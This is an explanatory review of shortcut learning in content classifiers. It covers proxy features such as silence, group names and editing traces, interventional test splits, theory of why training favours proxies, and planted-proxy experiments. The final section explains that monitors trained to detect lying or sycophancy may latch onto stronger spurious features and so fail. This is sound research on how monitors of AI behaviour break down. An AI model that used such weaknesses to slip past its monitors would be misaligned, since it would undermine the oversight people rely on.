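# Shortcut learning on proxy features in content classifiers, and how interventional test splits reveal it

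## What a proxy is, and how separating it from the label tests a classifier

A content classifier assigns a piece of content to a class, such as toxic or not, attack or benign, fake or real. Developers train it on labeled examples, then count how often it labels new examples correctly. This test can fail to reveal a fault called shortcut learning, in which the classifier gets the labels right by using a feature that merely accompanies them.

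Silence is a well-documented proxy in the detection of synthetic speech. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained a small classifier on the output of a ready-made speech model to separate recordings of people from machine-generated speech in ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark. The detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it rejects real speech as often as it accepts fakes, was 1.48%. But the benchmark's real recordings begin with a median of 0.77 seconds of silence, and the fakes with 0.05 seconds. When Elabid and Arar trimmed the silence from both ends of the test recordings, the same detector's error rate rose to 7.75%. They also fitted a simple statistical model to the lengths of the silences alone, and its error rate was 18.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

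The true signal is the property of the content that people want the label to record, here that a machine produced the voice. A proxy is a different feature, here silence, that correlates with the label in the training data. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a proxy and fails when the proxy no longer correlates with the label.

Reliance is how much the classifier's output changes when the proxy changes but the true signal does not, so it is a matter of degree. An error rate of 7.75% is far better than guessing, so the detector must have learned a good deal from the voices too. Elabid and Arar trained another detector on trimmed recordings, and trimming the test audio raised its error only from 5.37% to 5.99%, so it relies on silence far less. On the benchmark as published, it looks much worse than the first detector, with 5.37% error against 1.48%.

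Some proxies come from how people gathered the data, and others exist in the world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) calls these sampling-induced and world-induced. The names of social groups are a world-induced proxy for toxicity, because hate speech often mentions the groups it attacks. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) explains that classifiers therefore come to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity and penalise neutral or anti-racist text. More careful sampling would not remove a world-induced correlation.

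Researchers disagree about what separates a proxy from ordinary evidence. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three answers in the literature: the feature predicts well on familiar data but fails when the data change, its link with the label is not causal, or small adversarial changes to the input can overturn it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) states the first answer in terms of information. During training, a spurious feature adds information about the target beyond what the core feature gives, but in deployment it adds none. On that view, whether a feature is spurious depends on where people use the classifier. Steinmann and colleagues start from the intended task instead. In photographs of birds, the habitat is a proxy if the task is to recognise the bird, and vice versa. The two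 views are reasonably compatible, since the intended task determines what counts as a proxy and the change in the data determines whether a rule that uses it is a shortcut.

Li and colleagues also prove that any classifier with less than perfect accuracy has at least one shortcut in their formal sense. This follows almost directly from their definition, which counts the classifier's own verdicts as a feature. Researchers therefore have to specify the proxy in advance for a test to be useful.

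### Clever Hans

The basic method for exposing a shortcut is older than computing. In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans appeared to add, read and tell the date, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described testing him with number cards. Hans got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 when nobody present knew it. In tests with large blinders, he got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the number they expected. Pfungst then deliberately gave this cue at the wrong moment. He asked for the sum of three and four but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped fourteen. Twenty-six tests of this kind had the same result.

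Until then, the cue had always accompanied the right answer, so no number of successful performances could show which one Hans was following. Blinders and questioners who did not know the answer removed the cue, and Hans's failures showed that he needed it. The mistimed jerk cued a wrong answer, and Hans's response showed that the cue was enough. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst could not decide in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted those trials as "not seen" would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

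### Aligned and conflict cases

With two classes and a proxy that takes two values, every example falls into one of four cells. The proxy points to the correct label in aligned cases and to the wrong one in conflict cases. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) filled all four cells for a detector of edited photographs. The proxy was a faint trace that the editing software leaves across the whole picture, including the unedited parts. The researchers added the trace to real photographs and removed it from edited ones. The table shows the share of pictures that the detector flagged as fake.

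| Correct label | Trace present (proxy points to "fake") | Trace absent (proxy points to "real") |
|---|---|---|
| Fake (edited) | Aligned: 89% flagged | Conflict: 11% flagged |
| Real | Conflict: 91% flagged | Aligned: 1% flagged |

The share of pictures flagged hardly changes down a column, where only the picture's true class differs, but it changes by 78 or 90 percentage points, depending on the class, along a row, where only the trace differs. Averaged over the two classes, the detector is right in 94% of aligned cases and 10% of conflict cases.

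An in-distribution test uses held-out examples drawn in the same way as the training data, so it has the four cells in about the same proportions. Let q be the proxy noise, the rate at which the proxy disagrees with the label in the training data. If the classifier's accuracy is A on aligned cases and C on conflict cases, its in-distribution accuracy is

(1 − q) × A + q × C.

When q is 5%, a classifier that relies only on the proxy can score 95% by getting every aligned case right (A = 100%) and every conflict case wrong (C = 0%). A classifier that relies on the signal and is 95% accurate on both kinds of case gets the same score. A larger test set with the same mix of cases would measure that score more precisely, but it wouldn't show which kind of classifier produced it.

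When q is zero, the data contain no conflict cases. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a set of real and generated faces in which all the real images share one JPEG compression setting and all the generated ones share another, so the file header alone separates the classes. One detector reached an AUC of 0.996 on this set, meaning that it ranked a random fake above a random real image 99.6% of the time. The AUC does not show how much the detector relied on compression.

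### Three ways to decouple the proxy

A decoupled split is a test set in which the proxy no longer predicts the label. An interventional split is a decoupled split that researchers make by setting the proxy themselves. They can edit the content, generate it to order, or assign the proxy at random. Examples include trimming silence from recordings and Pfungst's mistimed jerk.

Another way is to collect conflict cases that already exist. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that among texts about gay people, Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, correctly flagged 87 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 508 that were not hateful. The study suggests that the word "gay", once a common slur in online forums, may be the cause. But its example of a harmless text also contains the word "sucks", and the counts don't show which word caused the errors. Conflict cases can still be used to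 screen cues with little effort. *UNMASK* (2026) takes examples in which a cue is present and the correct label contradicts it, then checks whether the classifier gives the cue's usual label there more often than when the cue is absent. Only cues that pass go on to the more demanding stage of generating edited texts.

Holding out a whole source, such as a website or data set, doesn't require knowing the proxy, but it changes many things besides the proxy. The error of Elabid and Arar's speech detector rose from 1.48% to 18.26% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. With silence removed from both the training and test recordings, the error was still 15.08%, so most of the increase had other causes.

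Only setting the proxy deliberately is an intervention in the causal sense. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, while everything that does not depend on it stays the same. If the classifier's output then changes, the proxy caused the change. Selecting existing conflict cases is not an intervention, because whatever gave a text its unusual proxy value may also have given it unusual wording or made it harder to judge. Texts from a new source can differ in proxy, wording and difficulty all at once.

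*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to diagnose fake-speech detectors. In its causal graph, speech synthesis leaves intrinsic traces in the voice, and each production pipeline adds quirks, such as odd silences. The transmission channel, including telephone lines and the codecs that compress audio, affects real and fake speech alike. A detector may do badly on a new collection because the channel has changed, which hurts almost any detector, or because the quirks have changed, which hurts a detector that relied on them.

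To find out which, they added four seconds of silence to the start of the fake test recordings. The detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, rose from 0.004 to about 0.26 for a detector trained without altering silences, and from 0.20 to about 0.30 for one trained with random trimming of silence. A telephone codec raised the two detectors' detection costs by similar proportions, 81% and 68%. The difference in reliance on silence looks real, though the first detector's relative rise, more than sixtyfold, is so large mainly because its starting cost was tiny.

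An intervention also has to leave the true signal intact. When Rubio and colleagues filtered out all sound below 2 kHz in both classes, every detector got worse, which they attributed to lost evidence about the voice rather than to any proxy.

### Two measures and a worked example

The simplest measure on a decoupled split is accuracy on conflict cases. It should be compared with accuracy on aligned cases, since a hard task lowers both. A stricter measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four cells. The detector of edited photographs has a worst-group accuracy of 9%, on real pictures that carry the trace.

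The other basic measure is the change in output when only the proxy changes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applied it to four large language models used as hate-speech classifiers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless text, was between 95% and 97%. Changing only the group named in a hateful sentence reversed the verdict in 0.9% of the sentence templates for the most consistent model and 10.5% for the least consistent. Researchers can use this measure without knowing the correct label, as long as they are confident that the swap doesn't change it.

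Edited pairs can supply both measures. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on film reviews in which Morgan Freeman's name was correlated with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. The classifier labeled 76% of unedited test reviews correctly, 87% after they inserted the name that agreed with the label, and 57% after they inserted the name that disagreed. They warn that an average over the two classes can understate reliance on a proxy, because a fall in one class may cancel a rise in the other.

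Suppose a classifier can read the true signal correctly 85% of the time, while the proxy matches the label 95% of the time. Suppose also that the two classes are equally common, and that mistakes in reading the signal are equally common in aligned and conflict cases. A proxy follower always gives the label the proxy indicates, so A is 100% and C is 0%. A signal reader ignores the proxy, so A and C are both 85%. The last column shows a mixed classifier that follows the proxy on a random half of its inputs and the signal on the rest.

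| Test set | Share of conflict cases | Proxy follower | Signal reader | Mixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Proxy randomised | 50% | 50% | 85% | 67.5% |
| Correlation reversed | 95% | 5% | 85% | 45% |

The proxy follower scores highest of the three classifiers on the in-distribution test, ten points above the signal reader, so anyone choosing by that test would pick it. Training also favors following the proxy.

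Grunenwald and colleagues built a close counterpart from book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful. They inserted a marker word that agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the training reviews and 90% of the other, and added noise to the labels so that no classifier could predict them perfectly from the text alone. The classifier scored 81% in distribution and 12% when the marker always disagreed with the label. A classifier that used only the marker would have scored about 80% and 0%.

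Most real classifiers presumably resemble the mixed column, and the size of the drop shows where they fall between the proxy follower and the signal reader. By the formula above, the in-distribution score minus the randomised score equals (0.5 − q) × (A − C). With q at 5%, the mixed classifier's drop of 22.5 points implies a gap of 50 points between its scores on aligned and conflict cases, compared with 100 for the proxy follower and none for the signal reader. The calculation requires knowing q, which in turn requires marking the proxy correctly in each example.

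## Why training favours the easier feature

Training fits a classifier to the labels on data with the same mix of cases as the in-distribution test, so in the worked example both favour the classifier that follows the proxy. This explains only some shortcuts. In other tasks, classifiers learn the proxy even though the true signal determines every label and the proxy adds no information. These shortcuts have a different cause, and more data affects them differently.

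### When the signal is noisy

Suppose a classifier takes two readings from each item, one of the true signal and one of the proxy, and each reading indicates either "fake" or "real". Suppose also that the two classes are equally common and that the readings are conditionally independent, meaning that among items with the same label, an error in one reading doesn't change the probability of an error in the other.

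Before either reading, the odds of "fake" to "real" are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a reading that is right with probability p multiplies those odds by p/(1 − p) if it points to "fake" and divides them by the same amount if it points to "real". Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The best possible predictor therefore adds up the readings, counting "fake" as positive and "real" as negative, and gives each one the weight

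log(p / (1 − p)).

A signal reading that is right 85% of the time gets a weight of 1.73 in natural logarithms, and a proxy with 5% noise gets 2.94. Because the proxy's weight is larger, the sum has the proxy's sign whenever the two disagree. The table keeps the signal reading at 85% and varies the proxy noise.

| Proxy noise | Weight of the proxy | How often the proxy is right when the two disagree | Best predictor's accuracy in distribution | Its accuracy with the proxy randomised |
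|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 77% | 95% | 50% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 61% | 90% | 50% |
| 15% | 1.73 | 50% | 85% | 50% to 85% (a tie) |
| 20% | 1.39 | 41% | 85% | 85% |

The best predictor switches from the proxy to the signal when proxy noise passes 15%, the error rate of predicting from the signal. At 14% noise it always follows the proxy, and at 16% it always follows the signal. These two predictors score 86% and 85% in distribution, a difference few people would notice, but 50% and 85% when the proxy is randomised.

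Real signals are easier to read in some items than in others. The reading might be 99.9% certain for a blatant insult, which gives the signal a weight of 6.9, and 70% certain for a borderline remark, which gives it a weight of 0.85. The proxy has a weight of 2.94, so when the two conflict, the best predictor follows the signal on the blatant insult and the proxy on the borderline remark. This is probably one way that real classifiers come to resemble the mixed classifier in the worked example. It also means a test set full of blatant conflict cases can make reliance on the proxy look smaller than it is.

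The log-odds rule describes the best possible predictor, which training might not reach. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Hongmin Li (2026) proves that logistic regression with a ridge penalty, a standard method, does follow the proxy past the switch. Logistic regression fits a weight to each reading, and the penalty stops the weights from growing without limit. Once the proxy matches the training labels more often than the signal reading does, the fitted classifier makes the same prediction as the proxy on every input, whatever the strength of the penalty. Li also gives a bound for a learner that picks whichever reading makes fewer errors on the training set. In the worked example, the bound implies that this learner has at least a 99.3% chance of picking the proxy with 1,000 examples, and the chance approaches certainty as the data grow.

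Li also allows for training data pooled from several sources, where only the proxy's average accuracy matters. If the proxy is right 99% of the time in one source and 75% in another of equal size, it averages 87%. It is then more accurate overall than a reading of the signal that is right 85% of the time, even though it is less accurate in the second source.

Whether a learned proxy rule does harm depends on the data the classifier is later used on. Li simulated training in which the signal reading was right 77.5% of the time and the proxy 90%. The resulting classifier did worse than chance on a new source where the proxy was right only 35% of the time. On another source, where the proxy was right 85% of the time, it made fewer errors than the signal reading would have.

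Many features are graded, and for these the best predictor blends the two. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed data in which the label is a number equal to the signal plus random noise, and the proxy equals the label plus noise of its own. The signal's share of the weight is then

(proxy's noise variance) / (signal's noise variance + proxy's noise variance).

If the signal's noise has twice the standard deviation of the proxy's, the signal gets a fifth of the weight.

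Ye and colleagues also asked whether a network trained on such data still contains a usable version of the signal. A network's last layer takes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute, so they refitted only that layer, on data in which the proxy was useless. For a two-layer linear network, they proved that the error after refitting is below twice the best achievable if the signal has less noise than the proxy. If the signal has more noise, the error can be many times the best achievable.

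In experiments, whether further training helped depended mostly on whether the signal was less noisy than the proxy. In one, each image had a photograph on top, which carried the signal, and a handwritten digit below, which served as the proxy. For a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, further training on these correlated images raised accuracy after refitting by 6.7 points when the signal was less noisy than the proxy, and lowered it by as much as 12 points when the signal was noisier. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time, training did harm once the signal's noise was raised to 6%, just above the background's 5%. The dividing line isn't exact, though. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with hair color as the label and gender as the proxy, training still helped slightly with 10% noise in the signal and 6% in the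 proxy.

Careless annotation does not necessarily push classifiers toward proxies, because errors that affect all examples equally lower both features' agreement with the labels without changing which feature agrees more. To hold the proxy's noise constant, Ye and colleagues took half of their flipped labels from conflict cases, where the bird and background disagree. These cases make up only 5% of the Waterbirds training data, so at 10% signal noise, essentially all of them are relabeled to match the background. The resulting errors are closer to those of annotators who often rely on the proxy themselves than to those of annotators who are merely careless.

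### When the signal is perfect

In some tasks, such as telling hair color from a photograph, the true signal determines the label. The best predictor then ignores the proxy, however little noise it has. Hongmin Li's model suggests that training might do nearly as well. With a perfect reading of the signal, the same logistic regression still gives the proxy some weight, because this raises the classifier's confidence in more examples than it lowers. But the signal always gets more weight, so the classifier makes no errors on any source.

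Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, got a much worse result from data that are only slightly more complex. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the proxy z equals y 90% of the time. Each input is a list of 300 numbers, made up of 10 × z, then y itself, then 298 numbers of random noise. The proxy number is therefore ten times as large as the number that gives the label exactly. They trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, on 1,000 examples.

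The model labeled every training example correctly. On test data in which the proxy matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored under 40%, worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It got about 90% of test cases right when the proxy matched the label and about 30% when it didn't.

Classifiers are usually trained to minimise the log loss, which keeps shrinking as the classifier grows more confident in the correct labels but never reaches zero. An example's margin is the classifier's output multiplied by the label, so a correct verdict has a positive margin, which grows with the classifier's confidence. If some set of weights gets every training example right, gradient descent on the log loss moves toward the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any classifier that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

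A weight of 1 on the signal alone gives every case the required margin, with a penalty of 1. Because the proxy is ten times as large as the signal, a weight of only 0.1 on it gives aligned cases the same margin, with a penalty of 0.01. But the proxy gets the conflict cases wrong, so the classifier must fit those another way.

A classifier can use the random noise to fit the conflict cases. When the number of noise dimensions, d, is in the hundreds, one example's noise has almost nothing in common with another's, so the noise identifies the example. Suppose the weights on the noise are a small multiple of the sum of each conflict case's noise times its label. Each conflict case's margin then rises in proportion to d, because the sum includes that case's own noise. The margins of aligned cases shift randomly, by an amount that grows only with the square root of d.

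Suppose there are ten conflict cases and 1,000 noise dimensions, with B still at 10. A weight of 0.2 on the proxy puts aligned cases at +2 and conflict cases at −2. Noise weights that lift each conflict case by about 3 bring it to around +1. They shift each aligned case by only about 0.3, so nearly all aligned cases stay above 1. The squared weights sum to 0.04 for the proxy and 0.09 for the noise, a total of 0.13, compared with 1 for using the signal alone.

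Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the proxy than on the signal when conflict cases make up less than a tenth of the data, d is large enough compared with the number of conflict cases, and B is large enough. The memorised fingerprints are useless on new conflict cases, so accuracy there is 50% at best. The proof also covers classifiers with fewer parameters than training examples, such as this one, which had 300 parameters and 1,000 examples. Many researchers had attributed shortcuts partly to models having more parameters than training examples.

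More data can help when the signal is perfect. If the number of noise dimensions, d, stays fixed, more examples of the same kind add conflict cases until the theorem's conditions fail. When the signal is noisy, more data only makes the proxy's advantage more certain.

It's harder to say which explanation applies to real content. Puli and colleagues also trained a classifier on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups are the proxy. Standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.1%, and loss functions that discourage very large margins raised it to 68–70%. The improvement fits their explanation. But people disagree about what is toxic, so the signal is imperfect, and the log-odds rule may explain some of the reliance on the proxy.

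### Availability

Factor B makes the proxy easier to learn without making it more accurate. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

One study generated data from two hidden quantities, a core feature and a proxy, and embedded both in inputs of 100 numbers. It varied each feature's availability, meaning how easily a classifier can extract it, in two ways. Amplification multiplies a feature by a constant. Nesting passes it through layers of a random nonlinear network, which the classifier has to undo to recover the feature. Neither changes how well the feature predicts the label.

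Neither feature predicted the label perfectly in these data, so even the best classifier relies partly on the proxy. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the proxy minus the best classifier's reliance on it. To measure reliance, they ran each model on a grid of 900 inputs that paired every proxy value with every core value, and compared how closely its classifications followed each feature. The reliance score is 1 for a model that uses only the proxy and −1 for one that uses only the core feature.

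When both features were right 90% of the time, eight-layer networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. In one setting, where the proxy was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, the bias grew with the number of layers. Nonlinear networks had a larger bias than linear networks of the same shape, which had little. Networks also relied too much on a lightly nested feature at the expense of a deeply nested one.

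Making a feature larger in an image amplifies it. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds images after enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background, or turning the background gray. Each change made the networks more accurate on conflict cases. None of the changes altered how often the background matched the bird, so this is good evidence that availability itself affects what a network learns. Networks pretrained on a large photo collection also showed the effect, though pretraining seemed to reduce it.

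Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to calculate how sensitive a two-layer network is to the size of each of two features. The kernel is a function that measures how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. In very wide networks it stays nearly constant during training, so what the network learns can be split into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. A linear network is always equally sensitive to the two features. In a network of ReLUs, common nonlinear units that output zero for any negative input, the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation has more influence. Class separation is the distance between the two classes' averages on a feature, and it rises with predictivity.

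By this formula, a feature that is right 85% of the time overtakes one that is right 90% of the time once it is about 24% larger. The effect at that point could be tiny, because the proof compares successive derivatives of a sensitivity measure, and the two features first differ at the ninth. The proof also uses a quadratic approximation to the ReLU kernel and assumes that examples of the same class lie very close together. It shows the direction of the bias in a simplified network, but the experiments are much better evidence that the bias can be large.

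### Why linear models look unbiased in one study and biased in another

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were nearly unbiased, while Puli and colleagues proved that a linear model can depend more on a proxy than on a perfect signal. The two results are compatible because the data and the training differ.

The noise dimensions are probably the most important difference. Hermann and colleagues used inputs of 100 numbers, but every number was a mixture of the same two features, so a linear classifier had no noise unique to each example that it could use to memorise conflict cases. Puli and colleagues likewise point out that the data had no noise dimensions in an earlier study where linear classifiers learned only the signal. Hongmin Li's model, in which a perfect signal always gets the larger weight, has no noise dimensions either.

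Hermann and colleagues also used a different loss, squared error, which is the squared difference between the output and the label. Doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves a linear model's outputs unchanged, so a feature's size does not affect the smallest squared error the model can reach. Size does matter for the max-margin classifier, because it must also keep its weights small and a larger feature needs less weight.

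Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, add a third difference, the spread of the examples. In their data, aligned cases form large clusters and conflict cases form small ones. They calculated how much weight a linear network trained with squared error gives to the direction of each cluster. If the cluster centers lie at right angles to each other, the weight is

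s × m / (v + s × m²),

where s is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its center from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose m is 1, and compare an aligned cluster with 45% of the data to a conflict cluster with 5%. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the aligned cluster has more than six times the influence. If the variance is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The assumption of tight clusters in Hermann and colleagues' proof thus removes most of this source of bias.

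In the same analysis, Lim and colleagues show that increasing the penalty on large outputs turns a log-loss classifier into the squared-error one, which still favours the large clusters. They conclude that the pull toward large margins can't be the only cause of shortcuts. Puli and colleagues had proved that, in their own data, a classifier with equal margins on all examples uses only the signal. The two results are compatible because one input number in Puli and colleagues' data equals the label exactly, so the signal alone brings the squared error to zero. No weighted sum of the inputs does that when the clusters are spread out.

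### Learning speed and randomness in training

A linear model can't use a signal that lies in a combination of features. Such signals are common in language, where a word may be harmless by itself and insulting in context. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a simple case in which each input is a string of values that are +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two differ. Neither of these two values alone gives any information about the label. The third value is the proxy, which usually equals the label, and the rest are random. A two-layer ReLU network can learn the combination if the proxy is absent.

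When the proxy is present, the network provably learns it first, exponentially fast, and this then suppresses learning of the signal. Under the log loss, an example with a large margin contributes little to further updates; at a margin of 5, it contributes less than 1% of the maximum. Once the network has learned the proxy, nearly every aligned case has a large margin, and too few conflict cases remain to drive learning. Accuracy tends to 100% on aligned cases and 0% on conflict cases, with about as much data as the network would need to learn the signal without the proxy.

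The proof assumes that proxy noise shrinks toward zero as the inputs get longer. When the noise rate is fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the signal too, in a separate group of units, while retaining the proxy. Longer training might therefore reduce a classifier's reliance on the proxy when 5% of its training data are conflict cases, but the theorem gives no estimate of how long that would take.

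A feature learned early doesn't always end up with more influence. In Lim and colleagues' clusters it usually does, because the directions of large clusters have large eigenvalues. But moving a cluster's center further from zero speeds up learning and, beyond a certain distance, lowers the final weight. They also found that a pretrained image network's kernel aligned better with "shortcut labels" than with the true ones on Waterbirds and CelebA. This result is weaker than it looks, because they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

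Li and colleagues suggest that the randomness of training also affects which feature a network learns. They model training as an evolutionary game in which each training example is a player that can push the network toward either the core feature or the shortcut. A player's payoff is the fall in its own loss. Players tend to switch to whichever strategy has had the higher payoff, and occasionally switch at random. The core strategy has the highest payoff if every player adopts it, but the shortcut is safer when players are split between the two. The game settles on the shortcut when each update uses the whole training set, but on the core feature when each update uses a small random batch, because some batches happen to contain mostly core players, which then do well.

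Batch training, which nearly everyone uses, can't prevent shortcut bias in general, because Hermann and colleagues trained their networks on batches of 64 and still found a strong bias. Li and colleagues' game assumes that separate subnetworks for the core feature and the shortcut already exist, and it corresponds only approximately to batch training. In their experiment with colored digits, accuracy was 98.06% with batches of 128 and 97.10% with the whole training set, but the test was in-distribution, so the difference is weak evidence about reliance on the shortcut. Their more modest result is more plausible. In their model and in simulations, more randomness in the updates lowers shortcut bias, and more noise in the data can raise it.

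### What theory leaves open about a deployed classifier

To use the log-odds rule to check whether its toxicity filter relies on the names of social groups, a company would need to know how noisy the proxy is in the training data and how accurately the filter can detect toxicity without the names. The filter's ordinary test score gives neither figure. Near the point where the best predictor switches entirely from one feature to the other, a small error in either figure can reverse the answer. The rule's simple weights are also wrong if the two readings are not independent, for example because comments that name a group are harder to judge.

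The theorems for perfect signals are also hard to apply. In their main theorem, Puli and colleagues prove that constants exist for how large d and B must be, but they don't give the values, so we can't use the theorem to tell whether a given data set falls within its range. The proofs also concern one signal and one proxy, or a few clusters, that the researchers specified in advance. A real comment has thousands of features, and nobody may have thought of the one that causes the problem.

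Even complete knowledge of the training data would not be enough to predict how much a network will rely on a shortcut. Puli and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CelebA with different learning rates and levels of weight decay, which keeps weights small, and its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points. Hongmin Li warns against replacing empirical audits with purely analytic arguments based on a minimal model.

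## Experiments that plant a proxy in the training data

Researchers can answer some of the questions that theory leaves open by planting a proxy, because they choose the proxy and its noise. They make the proxy agree with the label at a chosen rate in the training examples, train a classifier as usual, and test it on the combinations of label and proxy that were missing or rare in training.

Early experiments on text mostly planted crude proxies, such as a letter or a punctuation mark at the end of each example. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* that these were unrealistically easy to spot, and sorted text proxies into three classes. Occurrence proxies are particular words, sets of synonyms, or categories such as city names. Style proxies are levels of formality or a particular author's way of writing. Concept proxies are subjects that a text discusses,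 or opinions about them, when neither should affect the label.

The researchers planted all three kinds of proxy. In one experiment, restaurant and shop reviews opened with a sentence saying where the reviewer wrote them, and the higher the star rating, the more often the place was a country instead of a city. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted the rating correctly for 65% of test reviews when this pattern held and 38% when it was reversed. The test used cities and countries that never appeared in training, so BERT had learned to distinguish countries from cities in general, not just to recognize the names it was trained on.

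Newer models weren't always more robust. In beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues made opinions of the aroma match the mouthfeel rating, which was the label. When the two no longer matched, Llama 3 8B lost 23 points on a score averaged over the classes, while the older Llama 2 7B lost under 3. This may be because better models pick up subtler proxies.

### Which of two features wins

A 2026 study of "feature strength" tested what a classifier learns when two features predict the training labels equally well. In its main example, every training text is either Spanish code or English prose.

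| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, class X | Held out |
| English | Held out | Training, class Y |

Language and code are equally predictive because neither feature has any noise, so only availability can determine which one the classifier learns. Nothing in the data determines which feature is the proxy and which is the signal. The held-out cells show that the classifier learned language, because it grouped Spanish prose with Spanish code and English prose with English code.

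The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including formality, figurative language, lying, capital letters and a random string inserted once. These make 666 pairs, of which 663 allow all four combinations. They trained on each of those 663 pairs twice, once with the correlation running each way, which gave 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features.

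The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, in two ways. The first was fine-tuning, which trained the whole model further to output "X" or "Y" after a passage. The second was to keep the model fixed and train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. The main probe used the activations averaged over the whole passage.

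To score a contest between features A and B, the researchers took the classifier's log-odds in each held-out cell and averaged them:

D(A, B) = average of log(probability of the label A indicates / probability of the label B indicates).

Suppose a classifier gives Spanish prose a 99% chance of being X and English code a 90% chance of being Y. The odds in favor of language are 99 to 1 and 9 to 1. Their natural logarithms are 4.6 and 2.2, so the classifier favors language by an average of 3.4 nats. Each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

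The study's main finding is that a single number for each feature, its strength s, predicts most of these results:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. If leetspeak (writing "l33t" for "leet") beats Spanish by 4 nats and Spanish beats code by 3, leetspeak should beat code by 7.

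To test the rule, the researchers fitted the strengths to all pairs but one and predicted the result for the remaining pair. The predictions explained 74% of the variance in the results for fine-tuning and 85% for probes. The predicted winner was correct in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. But in about 40% of fine-tuning runs on nearly equal features, the model learned neither feature and gave almost every input the same label.

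### Why the rule works for probes

For probes, the rule follows from a little algebra. Suppose each feature shifts a passage's average activations by a fixed vector: +a for Spanish and −a for English, +b for code and −b for prose. Measured from the overall average, Spanish code is then at a + b and English prose at −a − b. A simple linear probe scores a passage by how far it lies along the line between them, in the direction a + b. Spanish prose is at a − b, so its score is

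(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe relies on language if language shifts the activations more than code does. A feature's strength is the squared length of the shift it causes, and the score is the difference between the two features' strengths. The measured shifts predicted the probes' results well, even for odd features such as the random string.

They predicted fine-tuning less well. Marks such as the random string were far stronger in fine-tuning than their small effect on the average activations would suggest, perhaps because the model can learn to attend to a single point in the text. The two methods' rankings of the 37 features correlated at only 0.63. Availability therefore depends on the feature, the model and the training method.

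### Weak safety features

Leetspeak and language, which affect nearly every word, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. If a monitor is trained to detect behavior such as lying, and all the examples of lying also share a stronger feature, like having come from one artificial data set, the monitor will probably learn that feature instead.

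Some features may have lost because they were less conspicuous, since a passage counted as lying if it contained a single clear falsehood, whereas leetspeak changes the whole text. The researchers therefore rewrote passages to make the losing feature as blatant as possible. One rewritten passage attributes the tides to clockwork engines that "Emperor Neptune VII" installed beneath the Atlantic in 1812. A classifier trained on emotional lies and unemotional truths still put this unemotional lie with the truths, at odds of about 270 to 1. Across features, the rewriting shifted fine-tuned classifiers by an average of 3.7 nats and probes by only 0.2, whereas clear wins were commonly 5 to 20 nats or more.

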